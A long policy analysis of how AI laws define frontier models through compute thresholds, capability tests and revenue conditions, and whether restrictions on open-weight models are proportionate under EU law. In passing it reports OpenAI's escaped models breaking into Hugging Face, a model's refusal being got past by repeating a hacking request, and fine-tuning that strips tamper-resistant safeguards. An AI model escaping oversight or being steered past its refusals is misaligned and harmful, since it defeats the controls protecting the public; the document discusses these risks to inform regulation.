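The EU, three US states and South Korea have written compute thresholds into law. The rows on New York and Illinois draw on Maldonado's comparison in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |
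| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Strictest duties only above $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus further criteria set by the ministry | None |

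The EU's AI Act targets models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to qualify, but its provider may argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold. In the three states, the compute threshold alone defines a frontier model, so the definition includes harmless models above it and misses dangerous ones below it.

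A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue condition to correct a crude threshold and avoid over-burdening smaller startups. A later California Assembly (2025) analysis records that the figure rose to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, leaving the yearly recommendations in its place. The legislature must therefore pass a new law each time it wants to change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a simpler procedure in which Parliament and the member states can object.

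Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of these numbers. The Biden administration first used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That projection may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's.

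### Frontier models under 10²⁶ operations

The strongest evidence against the American threshold comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discloses that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers compute an insufficient indicator of capability.

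According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks a compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that because of reliance on it, the rules had already failed to cover the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. If he is right, the threshold excluded the kind of incident that frontier laws are meant to cover.

The disclosure does not cover every Claude model. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows Mythos and Fable to be above 10²⁶. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that this year's better methods could now produce a model of that level with about 10²⁶. By his estimates, the threshold still catches the most dangerous tier, but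 only barely.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, and established companies can often absorb new compliance costs better than their rivals. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. A regulator with access to the training records could check the figure, and a company preparing to sell shares would be taking a strange risk by giving a false one.

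### How fast a fixed line ages

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If a capability costs C operations today, it will cost C / 6ᵗ after t years:

- today: 10²⁶
- after one year: 10²⁶ / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵
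- after two years: 10²⁶ / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

If the compute needed to train the model falls sixfold each year, it drops from 10²⁶ FLOP to below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If it falls only threefold each year, this takes about 25 months, which is still short for a law.

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI derives software efficiency from the trend in models' capabilities and data on the compute used to train them. If those data overstate the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, efficiency has improved faster than estimated. Kaplan's disclosure makes that more likely, at least for Claude.

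How much this harms a law depends on its aim. A threshold of 10²⁵ can work for years if the aim is to watch whichever models are currently the best, provided leading developers keep using more compute than that. If the law is meant to catch every model that can write working exploits for power-grid software, the threshold starts failing as soon as a smaller training run can produce one. It fails sooner when developers don't need a large run. Maldonado points to distillation and to compressed versions of large models, which inherit much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed them.

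EU law tolerates some of this. In *Arcelor Atlantique* (2008), a steel company objected that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and aluminium. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme, partly because adding some 34,000 chemical plants would have made it very hard to run at the start. It held that lawmakers could begin with a narrower scope if they used objective criteria and reviewed them at reasonable intervals. *Arcelor* was an equal-treatment case, but its reasoning fits the consistency requirement well. A compute threshold would probably pass when first adopted, but it would be hard to defend after three years without an update, since the same capability would by then cost about a two-hundredth as much.

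### Would another kind of line work better?

At the necessity step, the obvious rival to a compute threshold is a capability test, because it measures what lawmakers actually worry about.

For weapons risks, the test is often an experiment with people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes giving novices a simulated version of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. The difference estimates the model's marginal risk. The design is excellent but needs many participants. Suppose 8 of 40 people succeed without the model (20%) and 14 of another 40 succeed with it (35%). The measured gain is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the result is compatible with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size, the experimenters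 would need about 135 people in each group, so a dangerous model can pass a trial that is too small.

Tests can also stop distinguishing between models, as HonestCyberEval does once every new model passes it. The evaluation organisation METR reports a related problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which finds that AI research skills are also getting harder to measure.

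Developers can also influence the measurements used to classify their models. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the term "risk hacking" for companies choosing a way to quantify their own risk that puts them in a lower category. The paper is about AI systems in uses such as the justice system, but a model developer has the same incentive to pick an easy test or to stop before finding the prompts that bring out a model's full ability. Compute thresholds are even simpler to avoid, since a developer can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶.

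Outside testers help only if they can publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions on how far AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers. A court reviewing a threshold decision based on such an assessment would have to see the redacted parts, much as judges read secret files in the security cases.

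In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training. As a measure, it falls between compute and capability. A loss limit would not go out of date when efficiency improves, because loss measures the result of the computation.

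Kaplan's data show the weakness of a legal limit on pretraining loss alone. According to Radar Digital, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Such a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns brings safety risks. Anthropic proposes combining tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems.

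Company size is far easier to check than any of these, and using it as a threshold protects developers who can't afford lawyers. But it measures a company's ability to pay. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors but no revenue would escape California's strictest duties until its sales grew, even if it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations.

User numbers are a good guide to harms that grow with reach, such as manipulation, but a poor guide to rare disasters, which need only one capable attacker. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, so a rule based on user numbers would have treated one of the most dangerous models of the year as a niche product. Such a rule would also miss any model that a company keeps for its own staff.

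Case-by-case designation avoids relying on any single number. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider: parameters, training data, compute, input and output types, benchmark results, reach and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes a large market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use a model. The Commission can start a case itself or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can therefore designate a distilled model that every threshold would miss, but each designation requires evidence and a reasoned decision, and developers may replace a model within months.

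Under Article 52, a provider can argue that a model meeting the compute condition is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can present this argument with the notification it must send the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months and must give new, detailed reasons.

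None of these alternatives is better than compute as a first filter, because each is later, slower or easier to dispute. A law that uses compute as its only criterion is harder to justify at the necessity step. The EU combines a compute-based presumption with a right to rebut it and a power to designate models, which exempts more harmless models and catches more dangerous ones than a compute threshold alone, but requires more paperwork. A state that imposed a severe restriction based only on a compute threshold would have to explain why it didn't adopt the EU's approach.

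### Thresholds in company frameworks

Companies set their own capability thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. They specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

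The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In August 2026, the Critical level led OpenAI to delay Astra and start work on protections, but it did not lead to a permanent ban.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. This is sensible for a company judging its own product. But EU courts normally place the burden of proof on the state, and a government that restricted access because it could not rule out a danger would reverse that burden.

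DeepSeek's policy sets a relative threshold, the level of leading closed models. This tracks marginal risk better than a fixed threshold, but it becomes more permissive as those models improve, even if defenders have not yet fixed the flaws that last year's best model could find. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness.

### What crossing the line sets off

An imprecise threshold includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and the harm from each mistake depends on which rules apply to models above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold catches 40 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and misses 3 other dangerous ones. Suppose also that reporting costs a developer $1 million per model, while an access ban costs users and developers $200 million per model.

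| | Reporting duty | Access ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost imposed on 35 harmless models | $35 million | $7 billion |
| Benefit needed from each of the 5 dangerous models caught | $7 million | $1.4 billion |

The error rate is the same in both columns, but the ban has to achieve 200 times as much to be worth it. The 3 missed models widen that gap, because they hardly reduce the value of reports on the other 5 but weaken a ban by giving attackers models to switch to. If 60% of attackers switched, only 40% of the ban's benefit would remain, and each banned model would have to yield $3.5 billion to cover the burden.

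Developers' reports also help policymakers correct the threshold. Policymakers face what GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench bad rules and acting late can leave serious risks uncontrolled. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The American state laws fit this purpose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while one that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a full risk framework as well, according to another California Assembly analysis. If a model turned out not to belong in the category, its developer would have lost some staff time, but its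 users would not have been affected.

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, objects that a lower threshold would make even such duties too broad. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). In November he added that leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, and that small developers would bear relatively higher costs, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. Kaplan's figures weaken the comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold. His point about costs is stronger, because at the H100 prices assumed above, a startup with $14 million to spend on chips could cross 10²⁵.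 A revenue condition would address most of this concern, and McCandlish's recommendation covers only large developers.

The same draft set a much higher bar for blocking a model, which would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

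The two-level structure seems proportionate, whatever the merits of the specific numbers. Compute is enough to decide who must test and report, but a ban should depend on evidence about the particular model. Even so, a ban that requires near-certainty of 50 casualties would probably come too late to prevent them. California may be moving in a similar direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would not need a compute threshold, but the state would have to justify each order on its own facts, which is appropriate because a shutdown cuts off every user at once.

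## Can restrictions on open-weight models pass the test?

A short hold on releasing a single model's weights could pass a proportionality test if the model is well ahead of every other open-weight model and evaluations show a real danger. A general ban on publishing weights would probably fail. A national ban on a model weaker than those people can already download from abroad would probably fail too.

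### What changes once the weights are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up vetting, monitoring, account bans and safety classifiers. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is weak even before anyone fine-tunes it away. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

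Publication also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. The US order of 12 June would not have interrupted a Canadian company that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs the weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and well over a hundred other organisations signed in July, argues that open weights increase competition and prevent customers from being locked in to one supplier. Defenders can use open weights too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the model repository that OpenAI's escaped models broke into, has used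 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

Many of the benefits come from small models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava leaf disease on a phone without a signal. A restriction aimed at the strongest models need not affect either.

### Six possible restrictions

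| Restriction | What the state does | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | Forbids developers to release weights above some threshold | Customers of the developer's service |
| Licence | Requires permission for each release | Service customers, and everyone once permission comes |
| Testing before release | Requires tests for dangerous abilities and decides what follows from a bad result | Everyone, if the model passes |
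| Delayed or staged release | Makes the developer start with a service and publish the weights later | Service customers first, everyone later |
| Data filtering | Makes developers leave dangerous material out of the training data | Everyone, without the missing knowledge |
| Hosting limits | Makes download sites and cloud companies refuse certain models | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware |

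Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a version of staged release. According to SmarterX, access would widen from monitored APIs to full publication only when the evidence supports it. Every step except the last is reversible, unlike the stages of GPT-2's release.

### No publication ban so far

No government appears to have barred a developer from publishing weights in 2025 or 2026. The Biden administration created an export-control category for model weights in January 2025 but exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department deleted the category this November. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the same department, considered options including licences and staged release, but advised the government to collect evidence rather than restrict weights at that point.

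The debate returned in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as American frontier models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models. Officials reportedly also considered barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

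*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models excludes American open-weight models. This seems backwards, because a developer can't act on a bad review once the weights are released.

In the EU, the AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends once a model poses systemic risk, but the Act is harder to enforce against weights that anyone can download. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025 while the weights stayed available on Hugging Face. CEPS proposes legal duties for the platforms that distribute models.

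China could do the most to restrict open-weight models, because its companies publish most of the best ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. The draft export controls of October could restrict open weights if the ministries treat an upload to a public website as deployment abroad.

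### What can one country's rule achieve?

Whether a restriction on weights is suitable depends on how soon people could get a comparable model elsewhere. Researchers estimate the lag between open and closed models by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses only cyber tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own set of tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the lag in days as of 3 December.

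| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, cyber, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
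| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Much of the spread in the table comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on AISI's short tasks and by nearly seven on a long simulated attack.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large practical difference. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41. But Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

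These lags give a rough measure of what a restriction buys. Let *a* be the number of days by which the restricted model trails the closed frontier, and *b* the same figure for the best open-weight model outside the rule's reach. If the lag holds steady, the restriction keeps the model's abilities from the public for about *b* − *a* days, and for no time at all if the result is negative. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, which gives three cases:

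- A US rule that withholds Ergo: 93 − 177 = −84, so it gains nothing.
- A US rule that withholds a frontier model on its launch day: 93 − 0 = 93 days.
- A Chinese rule that withholds Kimi K3.1 Pro: 177 − 93 = 84 days, if Ergo is the best open-weight model from outside China.

In the 1980s British courts stopped newspapers from printing allegations by Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer whose memoir *Spycatcher* the government wanted to suppress. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the bans were acceptable at first, but not after the book had gone on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. A ban on publishing Ergo would fail for much the same reason.

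Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do even less against misuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out in July that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban could serve another aim, such as keeping the power grid free of suppliers that Beijing can pressure, but then the government would have to justify it the way Estonia had to justify its rules on Huawei. A writer for Brookings also expects bans to invite retaliation.

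This reasoning doesn't stop a country from acting first. EU courts accept partial measures, and 93 days is a real contribution if defenders use them. A restriction that gains no time isn't a partial measure, and it may backfire. A Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the world towards Chinese models. The gains grow if several countries act together. Amodei, who wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, says the tests would have to be global and that China might agree at least on biological weapons.

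### Marginal risk and its limits

Counting days is a simple way to measure a model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked what an attacker could already do with a search engine or a closed model, how well existing defences work, and only then what an open model adds. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to answer these questions.

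Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous attackers could make it. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained the model to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" danger level, though it might have added slightly to the biological ability of existing open-weight models. This is the right kind of test because the version that matters is the one attackers can make. But OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, so a regulator would want to repeat the test.

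Marginal risk includes reductions in the cost of an attack as well as in the skill it requires. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working one-click exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its provider would have a chance to notice.

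The usual reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by a relative 5%, and regulators consider that increase negligible. After 15 releases the chance has about doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though regulators considered each increase negligible. The argument can also become circular if two laboratories each justify releasing a model on the grounds that the other will.

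A regulator could measure each model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025. That would reveal the accumulation of risk, but this measure fits badly with proportionality, because withholding the sixteenth model does nothing about the other fifteen. It is probably better to keep marginal risk as the measure for an individual ban, and to treat accumulation as a reason for rules that cover every developer and for spending more on defence.

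### Would safer weights do instead?

A ban on publishing model weights is unnecessary if developers can make open weights about as safe as a hosted model. The two main methods researchers have tried are training a finished model to resist tampering and never teaching a model dangerous material.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that resist tampering. During training they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to recover forbidden knowledge, and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail. They reported that the safeguards held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the attack, some as minor as a different random seed, could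 be enough to break them. A state could hardly rely on safeguards that may fail when an attacker changes such settings.

Data filtering has done better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost and did not visibly harm unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for as many as 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, equivalent to about 2,250 books of 100,000 words. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

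Filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. So filtering is probably more effective against a novice who relies on the model's knowledge than against a trained biologist who has the papers and needs help applying them. The models tested were also very small. MiniMax's M4 has almost 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be able to reconstruct missing facts from general science.

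Filters also make mistakes. To address this, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) proposes a training method that steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. Amodei also calls recent work on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio promising.

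Data filtering does not transfer easily to hacking. A filter can remove papers on dangerous viruses and leave most of biology intact, but much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it. Filtering therefore works less well than withholding weights against cyber risks. It comes closer against biological risks, especially since the fair comparison is with a real hosted model, which users can sometimes jailbreak and competitors can distil.

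Filtering alone doesn't make a ban unnecessary, because it is less effective than a ban. But a regulator can combine measures, for example by requiring filtered data and a test that includes malicious fine-tuning, and holding back only the models that fail. A general ban would then add little. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also combine technical safeguards with standards and public preparedness.

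Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model is a weaker alternative. According to a Just Security article on export controls, these checks would defeat the purpose of open access, and one approved user could pass the file on.

### What the encryption controls showed

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), an article by the London law firm Bristows, explains that this failed because strong encryption became freely available around the world, most famously through the program PGP. The rules then held back American companies without any real gain in security. This case closely parallels a US ban on Ergo.

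The comparison with encryption is weaker for frontier models. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model from a paper without a very expensive training run. Only a few companies can therefore release such a model, and governments know who they are. The harms also differ. Encryption protects its users, and the government objected that it could no longer read their messages, whereas a model can help a user attack someone else.

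Hardware also limits who can misuse open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of M4 takes up 2.7 terabytes, which requires at least 34 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that many, so most would have to rent them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A writer for Tech Policy Press makes the same case for a ban that covers Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Such a ban would make misuse harder for a while. However, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year, and renters can also use foreign cloud providers.

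Limits on hosting would have to be specific. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011) the EU Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. A duty to remove a named model after notice would be much easier to defend than a duty to scan every upload for altered copies, though the removal duty would also be easier to evade.

### Are model weights speech?

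The most relevant American cases arose from two disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion without ensuring prompt judicial review. The ruling is weak precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place.

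Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code but needed a licence to export the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also performs functions, which the government may regulate if the regulation meets a moderately demanding test.

Lawyers disagree on whether this reasoning covers weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it does not, because people read source code while weights mainly instruct machines. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of human expression and so count as "pure speech", which would subject restrictions to the strictest review. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the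 First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights, yet still treats limits on open release as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

Rozenshtein seems right about the numbers themselves, since people can't learn anything by reading 2.7 trillion of them. But researchers publish weights so that others can check their findings, and banning this interferes with scientific communication even if the weights aren't speech. This interference is easier to establish under European law. In *Autronic* (1990), a case about a company that wanted to show Soviet television at a trade fair, the Strasbourg court held that freedom of expression covers the means of transmitting information as well as its content. The Charter separately protects scientific research. A European court could therefore accept that a publication ban interferes with rights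 and turn to whether the state can justify it.

### Weighing a release that nobody can undo

The release of model weights cannot be reversed, which is a good reason to check a model before publication. A licensing scheme would still need a deadline for decisions, as well as the published criteria and legal remedy that EU law requires of any prior authorisation. The Bernstein panel objected to the lack of such limits.

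How long a hold may last depends partly on the kind of danger, so the irreversibility of a release isn't enough to determine it. The July open letter says that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. That is plausible in cybersecurity, because the same model can find a flaw and help to fix it. Amodei doubts it for biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. A long hold is therefore easier to justify for biological dangers than for hacking.

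An invented example shows how the other factors interact. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of harm if its weights become public, two months of testing would catch 80% of dangerous models, and each month of delay costs users $100 million. Leaving aside what users lose when a model fails the tests, testing costs $200 million and prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 billion = $800 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worthwhile.

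Now suppose that an equally capable foreign model will be public three months later, and that the harm would build up evenly over two years. Holding back the domestic model then prevents only three of the 24 months of harm, or $100 million, and testing costs twice that. If the foreign government required the same tests, the benefit would return to about $800 million. A state that orders a hold should therefore review it whenever another developer publishes a comparable model, and lift it if it no longer denies attackers any capability.

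## How does the EU AI Act weigh access against risk?

The EU AI Act mostly leaves companies to decide who may use their models. It puts duties on providers, including foreign ones that supply models in the EU, and makes those duties stricter as the risk rises, but it does not sort users into tiers or by nationality. The European Commission can intervene in access only if a provider fails to meet its duties or a model looks dangerous. Since a few large companies bear most of the burden of these duties, most of the Act's rules for these models would probably pass a proportionality test. A recall is harder to justify, because it takes a model away from all its European users.

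### Duties that grow with the model

The basic duties cover every general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

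Article 53(2) frees open-source models from the first two duties, presumably because anyone can study a public model. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and pass on the model, and the provider must publish the weights. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence that allows only research, or makes very large companies ask for permission, does not qualify. Narrow safety restrictions can be acceptable if they use objective and non-discriminatory criteria. An open-weight developer that excludes a whole group of users may therefore lose the exemption.

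The full duties apply to systemic-risk models, which the Act identifies mainly through a compute threshold that providers can contest. Article 55 requires their providers to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

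Open-source models get no exemption from Article 55, but its duties are poorly suited to them once copies are out of the provider's control. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so whoever does it usually has no duties under Article 55.

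### The Commission's powers, from documents to fines

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had four powers over their providers since 2 August 2026. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

| Power | Trigger | Wording on need |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission is checking compliance, or the panel asks for information | Extra information must be "necessary"; a request for the panel must be necessary and proportionate |
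| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The documents are insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel | No separate test, but the request must give reasons |
| Request measures, up to a recall (Article 93) | A breach of duties, or an evaluation that raises serious concern; no specific trigger for a restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
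| Impose fines (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to comply with the other three powers | The amount must respect proportionality |

A request for documents takes up the provider's staff time and may expose trade secrets. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

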